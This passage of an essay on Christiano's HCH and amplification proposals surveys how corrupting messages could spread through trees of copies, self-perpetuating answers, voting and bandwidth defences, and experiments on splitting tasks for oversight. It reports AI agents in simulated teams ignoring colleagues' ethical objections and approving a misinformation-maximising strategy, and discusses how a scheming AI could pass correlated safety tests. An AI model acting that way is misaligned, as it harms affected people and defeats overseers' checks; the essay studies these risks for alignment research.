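Christiano uses "attack" for any series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, whether or not anyone designed it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) gives misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as possible examples. A copy might come across such an argument by chance or find it in the tree's original question. It could then repeat the argument in its answers and sub-questions, and every copy that read them would have the same weaknesses. In the ten-level tree, a copy at the second level has about 111 million copies below it, which the argument could reach through sub-questions.

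Bad messages can spread even if everyone stays loyal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, imagines a copy far down the tree who ignores the assigned task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then gives an argument. Each person above must decide whether to pass the message on. A message from the tenth level reaches the final answer only if nine people pass it on. This happens about once in 500 attempts if each person passes it on half the time, and 39% of the time if each does so 90% of the time.

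People are more likely to pass on a message if it is true, but also if it seems urgent or frightening. With a billion people at the bottom level, the tree can select very strongly for messages that readers feel they must repeat.

A trick that depends on an exact string of characters won't survive this process, because it stops working as soon as somebody paraphrases it. A message that draws on an ordinary human tendency is more likely to survive, because each reader may restore what the last one left out. A very sad message, for example, may prompt a very sad reply even if the details change. Political ideologies have spread in a similar way, persuading people to abandon their earlier goals and recruit others. So testers who look only for bizarre inputs could miss the messages most likely to spread.

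An outsider could also plant a message deliberately. Wei Dai pointed out that a hostile AI could search for a question that looks harmless but leads the tree to produce a corrupting question internally. The people in the tree might then be exposed to the result of a dangerous search even if they never ran one themselves.

### Answers that keep themselves going

The equation that defines HCH, M(q) = H(q, M), can have bad solutions if questions don't shrink as they are passed down. A reader of Christiano's original post suggested a "universal answer", a text U that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving U as their own answer. If the machine answers every question with U, a person who consults it reads U and then writes U. The machine has predicted that person perfectly, so it satisfies the equation.

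A novel by Yudkowsky contains a similar trap. A boy with a time machine wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429. He plans to check whatever pair of numbers arrives from his future self, and to send back a different pair if it is wrong. He reasons that only the correct factors can produce a consistent loop. The note that arrives says "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". It frightens him so much that he copies it out and sends it back, so this loop is consistent too.

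Christiano said designers would need to do some work to rule out such solutions, and that he wouldn't count on a training method to find the right answer on its own.

A finite tree gives some protection. The people at the bottom answer without consulting anyone, so nobody repeats U unless someone writes it first. The training loop has the same protection at the start, because model A₀ imitates people working alone. But if a later model starts giving U, the people who consult that model will repeat U, and the next model will learn it from them. The training score won't reveal the problem, because U is exactly what those people wrote.

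Milder failures seem more likely than outright brainwashing. A person who starts with a mistaken philosophical view may consult copies who share it, then take their replies as confirmation. A limit on the number of calls rules out answers that are purely self-fulfilling predictions, but it doesn't prevent mistakes the person would have made alone.

### Voting among copies

Even a good person has occasional lapses, and the more contributions an answer depends on, the more likely it is that at least one contains a lapse. Reliability amplification, Christiano's term for reducing this risk, combines several copies that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often.

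The simplest method is a majority vote. Take a tree with four levels in which each person consults ten copies. It contains 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 people. If each person gives a bad answer 1% of the time, we should expect about 11 bad answers. Now replace each person with three copies and use the majority's answer. If the copies err independently, the chance of a bad majority is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

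The expected number of bad answers falls to about 0.33, and the chance that the tree contains none rises from about 1 in 70,000 to 72%. This requires three times as much labour.

If all the copies err on the same questions, voting doesn't help, and the expected number of bad answers stays at 11. Even a small overlap matters. If one question in a thousand misleads every copy, and each copy errs independently on 0.9% of the rest, voting leaves about 1.4 bad answers, of which 1.1 come from the questions that mislead every copy. Voting can also make things worse. On a question that misleads each copy 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

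Ordinary voting also requires good answers to match, but two good plans may have nothing in common. In Christiano's version, three copies talk and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each copy has a 1% chance of being bad, there is about a 3% chance that one of the three is bad. If the other two can't recognise its proposal as bad, the group will choose it about a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to 1%. The method helps only if good copies can tell good proposals from bad ones better than chance.

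It also fails if the bad copy is much cleverer than the others. The discussion also leaves everyone less time for the task. On long tasks, if the group adopts the first step of one copy's private plan, it has to rely on that copy for the rest unless the others learn the plan well enough to continue it. Christiano warns that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, failures could spread through the tree and make the approach unworkable.

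Training on approval already provides some of this protection, because an overseer who errs 1% of the time changes the average reward by only about 0.01. Pure imitation involves no such averaging, so the model learns to reproduce lapses as often as they occur.

### Limiting what each person sees

Voting can't stop an argument that would persuade every copy. Christiano's proposed defence, security amplification, combines copies into a group that is harder to corrupt than any one of them. The group breaks each question into pieces too simple to contain an attack, so no copy has to read the whole question.

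He measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely it is to come up. The measure uses a procedure that chooses questions at random. Half the time, the procedure picks a random question and then one of the sub-questions that people would ask while answering it. The complexity of a question Q is −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that the procedure produces Q. A sub-question is simple if it could have come from many different questions. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or the consequences of the Spanish flu.

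Suppose each question leads to 16 sub-questions. A sub-question is guaranteed to be simpler than its parent question if the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions that could have produced that sub-question. For this guarantee to hold, the sub-question has to leave out about five bits of information about its parent.

For this to work, the simplest attack on one person must be more complex than the simplest questions the people in the tree need to ask. The group can then break down anything complex enough to be an attack. Christiano hopes to repeat the process, building groups out of groups, until no feasible attack remains. He admits that his definition of complexity isn't ultimately the right one.

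Christiano thinks a laboratory could test whether simple questions are safe. One tester who tries a question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten testers get through 2 million. By deliberately looking for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so he thinks it is practical to test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contain an attack. He feels fairly safe relying on that many questions and quite unsafe with 10³⁰, and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

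From these numbers, Saunders calculates that a person in the tree could read between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or look at between 6 and 24 pixels of a picture in 16 shades of grey. Saunders calls a person who works under such a limit a low-bandwidth overseer. Low-bandwidth overseers can pass on pointers to longer material, but a corrupted copy can't make any of them read a long argument. A high-bandwidth overseer can read as much as they like in the time allowed, typically between 15 minutes and a day.

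The low-bandwidth limit makes the person much less useful. The list of possible inputs is finite, so developers could record the person's response to each one in a lookup table and use the table instead. A tree of low-bandwidth people can therefore only do tasks that a tree of lookup tables could do. Christiano accepts that such a tree would translate French badly, because no one would see a whole sentence. After enough rounds, the tree might know no French at all and suggest using a dictionary. He hopes it could still learn to safely use outside help, such as human translators.

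Christiano is more hopeful about recognising images. He played three rounds of a game in which two people argued about what a picture showed. They broke each claim into simpler ones, such as a claim about the angle between the edges of a cat's ear, until they disagreed about a single pixel, which a judge could check. He thinks the honest player can win quite easily. But people don't normally look at pictures this way. Saunders says they would have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that instead of from normal human reasoning.

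The limit also makes the Chinese Room Bureaucracy worse, because someone who sees only ten words knows very little about the purpose of their work. Dai doubted that such people could do complex tasks without running a program they don't understand. Hubinger wants to forbid running such programs. He thinks people need to see much more, and he is sceptical that the low-bandwidth version can do very much.

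In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano awarded $3,000 for a comment by eric_langlois explaining why this part of his plan, security amplification, is probably harder than it looks. Another defence is to let copies reply that they can't safely answer a question, perhaps whenever it concerns politics. Dai objected that this would leave people without help on moral and social progress.

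Saunders thinks high-bandwidth overseers could be used on limited tasks for a limited time, while researchers look for something more secure. This seems the most practical option for now, though someone would still have to work out how large the tree can grow before it becomes unsafe.

### Would copies have the troubles of an office?

Wentworth also argued in 2022 that HCH would fail for the same everyday reasons as real bureaucracies, and nicknamed it "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Most officials are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still make poor decisions because it is difficult to coordinate people and divide work between them.

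Dai replied that HCH lacks two causes of these problems, because the copies share values and their labour is free. Economists usually explain the inefficiencies of firms and markets by assuming that people want different things. Employees exaggerate their contributions, for example, and sellers hide what they know. If everyone has the same goal, most of those explanations don't apply. Dai asked why shared values and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough to overcome the problems that remain.

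Wentworth argues that people with the same goal still lack information. The start-ups where Wentworth had worked had about 20 people each and plenty of coordination problems, even though hardly anyone tried to claim undeserved credit. When a project fails, even honest colleagues may not know whose part caused the failure.

Another participant gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours each week negotiating which activities to allow. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everyone already trusted the others to report honestly, but the payments saved a great deal of negotiation because each person could tell from the price how much a risk would harm the rest of the house.

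The example supports Wentworth's claim that members who share goals still need to exchange information. It also shows that a good rule can solve much of the problem with little effort. Rohin Shah argued that HCH has an advantage over human organisations because every member is the same model. Its designers would have to work out a sophisticated set of rules only once, whereas a human organisation has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this argument, but said that if the scheme's success depends on such rules, they should be central to the proposal and researchers should be testing them on people now.

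Shah also thought that a large enough bureaucracy might be able to use strategies unavailable to any human organisation. With two sub-questions per person, a hundred rounds of amplification would approximate a bureaucracy of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or 10³⁰. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone would need a positive reason to expect the trend to reverse. Wentworth's argument is stronger, since a larger tree also gives persuasive messages more chances to spread.

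Wentworth was more optimistic about copies who could choose how to organise themselves. Wentworth guessed that copies of Wentworth would politely refuse to work in the tree and form small teams, with discussion forums and rewards for solving problems. But Wentworth suspected that most people believe a bureaucracy of their own copies would avoid the usual failures, and that most of them are wrong.

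### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can't yet build an organisation from faithful copies of a person, but they can build one from copies of a language model. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran the same model. In each of the twelve tasks, a business goal conflicted with the interests of the people affected. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote business proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

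With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, an AI grader scored ethics from 1 to 7 by how well each proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The teams scored 2.9 points lower. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but the gap was still 2.3 points among proposals that attempted the task. Human raters who assessed 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

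The transcripts suggest why. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, contributed without considering them. When some agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then left them off later messages. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it without comment, even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

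This supports Yudkowsky's worry that good intentions can get lost when people divide up work. It also weakens the hope that shared values would be enough, because the members of each team ran the same model, though with instructions for different roles. Shen and colleagues also cite Srivastav and Zhang (2025), who found that attacks on language models succeed more often when the attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. In the simulated organisations, ethical constraints disappeared even though nobody had divided the work in order to get around them.

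These agents were not pure imitations of people, because developers had also trained them to be helpful and to follow rules. The experimenters had also chosen tasks in which business and ethics conflict. A decent person might be harder to ignore than these agents, or more likely to insist on knowing what a narrow task was for.

The results also varied by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap in the consultancy tasks shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap in the sepsis task almost disappeared. In the news task, both single agents and teams improved, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's GPT models, partly because GPT-4.1 already scored poorly on ethics when working alone. They also sampled 90 consultancy teams and found that size, roles and lines of communication made little difference. Training the members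 better can therefore remove much of the problem, but developers still have to test the whole group, because the gap in the news task remained.

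## Can hard thinking be split into short tasks?

Even with perfect copies of decent people, HCH can oversee a system cleverer than any one person only if many short efforts add up to more than one person could achieve. Ought tested this assumption, which it called the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis is that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into easier, self-contained sub-tasks. A sub-task is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing what it is for. For example, someone can work out an integral without knowing that it comes from a physics problem.

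Ought's *Factored Cognition* gives the example of a question about a field of physics that the person answering has never heard of. In 15 minutes with a computer, that person could look up facts and do some calculations, but couldn't learn the field. Nobody knows whether a tree of copies of that person, each working for 15 minutes, could answer the question, or whether some problems are too hard for a tree of any size.

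The training loop doesn't need an efficient way of splitting problems. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies do just 10% better than one, their joint answers still give the next model something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so one part of a task can depend on another. In their example, a person has to choose between two designs for a city's transit system. One copy estimates construction costs from comparable projects, another looks for groups of passengers whom a design would serve badly, and the person weighs the results. They expect this to work because human organisations often outperform individuals.

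Small gains from amplification add up only if distillation preserves enough of them. Suppose amplification improves performance by 10% and distillation loses 5% of the result. Performance then rises about 4.5% per round and doubles in about 16 rounds. If distillation loses 10% instead, each new model is about 1% worse than the one before.

### What an ideal tree could compute

As the transistor example showed, a large enough tree of people can in theory run any computer program. Ought concluded from this in a 2018 talk that if a tree fails to solve a problem, it's because the people in it have failed to come up with the right program through short tasks.

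Hubinger measured the power of an ideal tree using complexity classes, which group problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their length. P contains the yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. PSPACE puts the same limit on memory but none on time. EXP allows the time to grow exponentially. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP.

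*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that the plain tree can solve every problem in PSPACE, assuming that the human can be any polynomial-time program and that the models do as well as possible on their training objectives. For example, suppose that each player in a board game always has ten legal moves, the game ends after 20 moves, and someone wants to know whether the first player can force a win. Each person in the tree receives one position. If the game is over, they report who won. If not, they ask copies about the ten positions that could come next, and report a win for the player to move if any of those positions loses for the opponent. Each person does at most a few minutes' work, but the bottom level of the tree contains 10²⁰ people.

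With help from Sam Eisenstat, Hubinger strengthened the result for the plain tree in a follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. The proof works because a short number can identify any step of a very long computation. A copy asked about the millionth step can work it out from what other copies report about earlier steps. Adding pointers lets the tree solve any yes-or-no problem that some program can always answer in a finite time.

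These results depend on ideal conditions. A chain that goes back through a million steps needs about a million levels, and each round of training adds only one. The human must also follow the chosen program perfectly. In the proofs, the tree gets much of its power from people carrying out arbitrary programs, which Hubinger's safety instructions forbid.

One commenter saw the results as bad news for the safety argument. If PSPACE contains problems outside P, as most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, then ideal HCH could efficiently solve problems that real machines can't. In that case, no laboratory can build ideal HCH, and an argument that ideal HCH is safe may not apply to whatever the laboratory does build. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as analogies for comparing how powerful different proposals are in theory. That is a reasonable use, but the proofs provide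 no evidence that a person with 15 minutes can find a good way to split up a question about transit.

### People working ten minutes at a time

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment in which programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require some code. One example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when someone found the right answer, which the website could check.

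The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems and solved four, working 48 hours in total. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. It concluded that relay was probably less efficient than working alone, at least with inexperienced players, but it didn't compare the two rigorously.

We can't tell from the low success rate whether relay is unworkable or just slow. The 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes for each of the 40 problems, about as long as one person might need. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people. If relay worked but took five times as long as working alone, the players would still have left most of the problems unsolved.

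The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but nobody fixed a mistake in one line of code, because it was hard to find in a ten-minute turn. One participant sometimes inherited ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and could spend a whole turn reading them. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Someone who took part gave Wentworth a harsher account, in which players kept repeating one another's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

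Before anyone played relay, Rohin Shah guessed that one of the harder problems would take players more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or about 1,500 turns. He later said he would have been much more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

Unlike in HCH, the players in Relay formed a chain, and each could read the original problem and all the notes. They could not send out a sub-question and use the answer within the same turn, as people in HCH can. In 2019 Ought moved on to Mosaic, software that arranges the work as a tree and shows each person only one sub-question.

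Ought's next published experiment, in January 2020, tested whether people could check an argument when each person saw only one step. The team wrote short arguments, some valid and some not, for claims about film reviews. Participants saw neither the review nor the rest of the argument. This exposed some of the false claims, because their arguments contained a step that looked implausible even in isolation. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

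Disagreement about single steps matters more as arguments get longer. If a judge wrongly rejects a good step 10% of the time, a valid five-step argument passes every check only 59% of the time, and a valid 20-step argument only 12%. Ought expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and different guidelines for participants to improve the results.

### Early tests with models

In the 2018 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a hand-written program split the tasks, and no human took part. To find where 12 repetitions of a shuffle would take an item, for example, the program split the problem into finding where six repetitions would take it and then where six more would take it from there. The researchers knew before training began that the splitting method was correct.

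OpenAI's 2021 work on summarising books came closer to a realistic task. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, with feedback from people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an early success. But a book already comes in parts, so nobody had to invent a way to divide it. The method also suits summaries better than questions that depend on small details. A passing remark in chapter two of a detective novel may identify the murderer, but someone who sees only chapter two has no reason to put it in the summary.

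EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic. In one task, the model had to evaluate expressions with nested brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either by writing out each step or by giving the answer immediately. In another, it had to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions. Separate calls to the model identified the values needed and then combined them, much as copies do in HCH. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

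| Levels of nesting | Brackets, step by step | Brackets, direct | Functions, split up | Functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Working in steps helped at every level, and on the bracket problems its relative advantage grew from about four times to nearly eleven times. But it still quickly became unreliable. At three levels of nesting, 46% of the step-by-step responses had the wrong number of steps or contained an expression that made no sense, often because the brackets didn't match. EleutherAI also gave the model blank characters to process before a direct answer, to test whether extra computation alone would help. This made the results slightly worse, so the written steps themselves were helping.

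GPT-3 got 21% to 22% of multiple-choice word problems right, when guessing would get 20%. The model first had to work out which calculations the story called for, and the worked examples it was given often skipped that part. Current models do such arithmetic easily, but the experiment separates carrying out a known sequence of steps from finding the sequence, a distinction that later work has also had to make.

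### A million steps without a mistake

By 2025, researchers had largely solved the problem of carrying out known steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost never with more.

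Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call of a language model, which saw only what it needed for that move. For every move, the system kept asking for answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. It also threw out badly formatted responses, because a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have got the move wrong too. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

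pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A model that is right 99% of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a mistake to about one in a million per move, so the whole run succeeds about a third of the time. With a lead of four, the run succeeds about 99% of the time, and each move usually needs only four or five answers. Meyerson and colleagues completed the puzzle without an error and found that fairly small models were good enough.

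This is strong evidence that errors don't have to build up and ruin a long chain of tiny tasks, the way they did with GPT-3. But the method assumes that someone has already defined the steps, and that the right answer to each step is more likely than any wrong one. In the experiments, answers counted as votes for the same option only if they matched exactly, and two sound opinions about a transit plan would almost never match word for word. If a question misleads most copies, voting also makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how a system could find a good way to divide a task without being given one.

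### Models that decide how to split a task

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses that problem by storing a long text in a programming environment instead of showing it to the model directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, sends pieces to other copies of itself and combines their answers. This is close to strong HCH, in which a person can hold a pointer to a list of a million names without reading them all.

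Zhang and colleagues varied how many levels of delegation the system could use. At level 0, the model can write code but can't call copies of itself. At level 1, it can call copies that answer directly, and at higher levels those copies can call more copies. The table shows scores out of 100 on two tasks. One involves comparing pairs of entries across a long list, and the other involves answering questions about large collections of code.

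| Model and task | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, comparing pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, questions about code | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, questions about code | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

When OpenAI's GPT-5 read the whole list in the usual way, it scored 0.1 on comparing pairs. Letting it examine the list with code raised the score to 43.9 without any delegation, and three levels of delegation then raised it to 76.0, so most of the improvement came from using code. But Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model from Alibaba, got steadily worse at questions about code as the tree deepened. It often wrote faulty code, and when its copies could write code too, their failures passed up to the copies that had called them. A deeper tree can therefore do worse than a shallow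 one if the models in it aren't reliable enough.

Zhang and colleagues also tried problems made up of many smaller problems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them by itself, 50.6% when it could write code and call copies of itself, and 65.6% when it also had hints about how to split the problems. The results varied widely by subject. In chess, code and copies raised the success rate from 36.6% to 93% without hints. In mathematics and computer science, the model split the work badly without hints and did far worse than it did alone. Its success rate fell from 26% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11% in computer science. With hints, it rose to 32% in mathematics and 46% in computer science.

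Models can learn to split tasks better. The team trained a small model on 1,000 recordings of a much larger one working this way, and its scores rose by a median of 28%, even though the recordings came from unrelated tasks. This is encouraging for the training loop of Christiano and colleagues, in which a second model also learns to split questions by imitating someone who can. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies training for a stricter arrangement that resembles plain HCH, in which each copy starts with a fresh context, sees only its sub-problem, and returns only its answer.

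The experimenters already knew the right answers to all these tasks, which makes the results clear but also means they transfer only partly to oversight. If splitting a problem badly cuts the success rate in mathematics to a fifth, the experimenters notice at once, but an overseer who badly splits a question about an AI's motives may get a confident answer and never find out that it is wrong.

### Splitting up the work of oversight

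Two studies from 2026 tested splitting on the kind of judgement an overseer has to make. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model split each question into about nine sub-tasks and answered them, but people took over any on which its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined all the answers.

Compared with people answering whole questions unaided, this raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages of text, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required searching. It made no difference on three tests of spotting deception, and it lowered accuracy by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The comparison used only 122 questions from eight datasets, so each figure depends on a small number of answers. People received only 0.5% of the sub-tasks on the long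 passages, so the 25-point gain probably came mainly from the model working through the pieces itself.

The model failed on deception because of how it divided the task. Given a conversation in which an AI gave gardening advice, it produced sub-tasks about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. Every sub-task could have been answered perfectly without helping anyone detect the deception.

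This looks like a fault that better instructions could fix. In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had Google's Gemini split questions into sub-tasks, state the overall aim and explain why each sub-task mattered to it. On 3,957 questions, many of them about deceptive or unsafe behaviour by AI, groups of three people got 62.5% right without help and 64.5% right when Gemini split up the questions.

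But the people became worse at correcting the AI. On questions that Gemini got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The overall score rose only because they agreed with Gemini more often when it was right. On one set of detailed plans that would have been unsafe for an AI agent to carry out, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. Gemini had usually filled in most of the sub-task answers already (96% in one dataset), so people mainly reviewed its work.

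Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistance caused the changes. Still, the result is worrying for HCH because the training loop relies on a person to notice the previous model's mistakes. If splitting up a question encourages people to accept a model's answers to the pieces, the next model will learn those mistakes.

Better interfaces might reduce this problem, but two others would remain. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) consider how researchers could decide whether a new AI is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden aim. The researchers might ask how much an experiment on another model reveals about this one. That question is smaller than the original, but experts may disagree about it just as much. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is still useful if people can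 judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but it is an open question whether they can.

Putting the answers back together is also difficult, because they may share a hidden weakness. Suppose ten experiments each give a scheming AI a 50% chance of passing. If the experiments are independent, it has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing all ten. Now suppose they all rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming AI would pass every experiment if the assumption were false. Its chance of passing all ten is then about 10%, a hundred times higher. The copies could each check one experiment correctly and still miss the shared assumption, because noticing it requires comparing the experiments. Existing methods for splitting up questions provide no good way to account for it.

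### What the failures mean

Wentworth thinks people should have known the answer before anyone ran an experiment, because companies split up intellectual work every day and do it badly. For example, when a business owner hires a lawyer to write a contract, neither of them knows both the law and what the business needs. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the two could together. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, and they still have no general solution.

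A commenter with experience of engineering projects argued that ten people can design a better device than one, but only by explaining things to each other until they all understand much of the whole design. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the software, or to realise that the customer needs something slightly different. If a company replaced the ten engineers with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time, the commenter expected the project to collapse, because nobody would understand enough to see such solutions.

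Wentworth concludes that splitting tasks can lead to aligned AI only if people can split the large majority of real problems, so a steady supply of counterexamples is enough to rule out the approach. According to Wentworth, Christiano said in 2019 that he would return to more basic research if Ought's experiments failed, and by 2022 he had mostly done so. In 2023, however, Christiano still considered splitting up tasks a core part of how the leading laboratories planned to oversee AI.

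Defenders reply that Ought's experiments weren't a fair test of a large tree. Ought's example of a hard case is an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has spent weeks building concepts and habits of thought. People with 15 minutes each would have to replace these with explicit written steps, and Ought admitted that it wasn't clear how. One defender didn't expect a small group of people to solve such an exercise without further tricks, and didn't think Ought had expected it either. The plan was to use much larger trees, with software that would store and reuse earlier work and eventually learn to split problems itself. On this view, Ought chose tasks where success would support an argument for safety but failure wouldn't refute the hypothesis.

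The whole relay experiment did amount to only about 288 ten-minute turns, while the ten-level tree described earlier contains about 1.1 billion people working for a day each. But this defence also makes the hypothesis very hard to test with people, because if the failure of a small tree isn't evidence against it, the only decisive experiment would be too large to run.

Language models make larger trees practical, and results since 2025 weaken the broadest version of Wentworth's argument. Copies of a model can do much better together than one copy alone, and they can carry out a million steps without a mistake. But the results also support Wentworth's more specific point that the hard part is deciding where to divide a problem. GPT-5.2 lost most of its ability in mathematics when it had to make that decision without hints.

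HCH could be a useful overseer of software even if some problems, such as writing a good novel, can't be split into short tasks. But it must be able to judge whether its successor is deceiving people, and so far the evidence for splitting is weakest on that kind of question.

Ajeya Cotra, another alignment researcher, has proposed a fairer test, called sandwiching. People who lack expertise in a subject work with a model that has it, and experts judge whether the results match what an expert would have produced. Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, because the experts can provide reliable answers that the participants don't have. Wentworth likes the idea but expects the participants to do about as well as the business owner and the lawyer.

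## What models trained on many people's writing have inherited

Nobody has built HCH. The nearest thing we have to a test of imitating many humans is a base model, the language model that pretraining produces. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of books, web pages, code and conversations, and so it learns to imitate everyone who wrote that text.

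The test is imperfect because few people use a base model. Developers first post-train it to answer as a helpful assistant, using example conversations and then, usually, reward. Cohen and colleagues showed that keeping the post-trained model close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee that it will behave like one. So if an assistant misbehaves, the people it learned from may have behaved that way, the model may have copied them badly, or post-training may have added the fault.

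Bad behaviour that a model inherits from people would support Wei Dai's argument that people are unsafe to scale up, while errors in copying them would support Yudkowsky's doubts about inexact imitations. Faults caused by training with rewards are weak evidence about pure imitation, but they matter for Christiano's version of the scheme, which also uses rewards.

The cleanest evidence therefore comes from base models and from models trained only on human demonstrations. Even base models differ from HCH in an important way, because their training text includes insults, advertising and the dialogue of fictional murderers, whereas HCH would learn from selected people who are trying to answer a question well.

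### Copying a thousand individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how well a model can stand in for a particular person. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on American attitudes, and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with someone else. Two weeks later they repeated the survey and the games.

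In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received information about one participant at a time and predicted that person's responses. The team also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' responses to the same questions.

| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched (%) | Average error in the games (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35 | 0.39 |
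| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice | 59.3 | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4 | 0.27 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4 | 0.28 |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 0.29 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen with the interview and other survey answers | 75.2 | 0.24 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 0.21 |

Given the interview and survey answers, Opus 5.5 matched people about 92% as often as they matched themselves. The first version of the study, in 2024, reported 85% on a similar measure. These ratios make copying look easier than it is, because a program that gave everyone the most common answer would score 75%. Opus 5.5 closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and a person's own consistency.

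In the games, more information about the person didn't improve predictions. Opus 5.5 did no better than the sample average, which Park and colleagues attribute to its tendency to predict that people will maximise their earnings. The fine-tuned model had a lower error but predicted the same answer for nearly everyone, so it had learned the average but not how individuals differ. People's stated attitudes were much easier to copy than their choices with money at stake.

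Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model that person's answers to more than 500 questions and telling it to respond as that person. They then invited the people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as sharing misinformation and hiring by algorithm. The studies measured 164 outcomes among 1,784 people.

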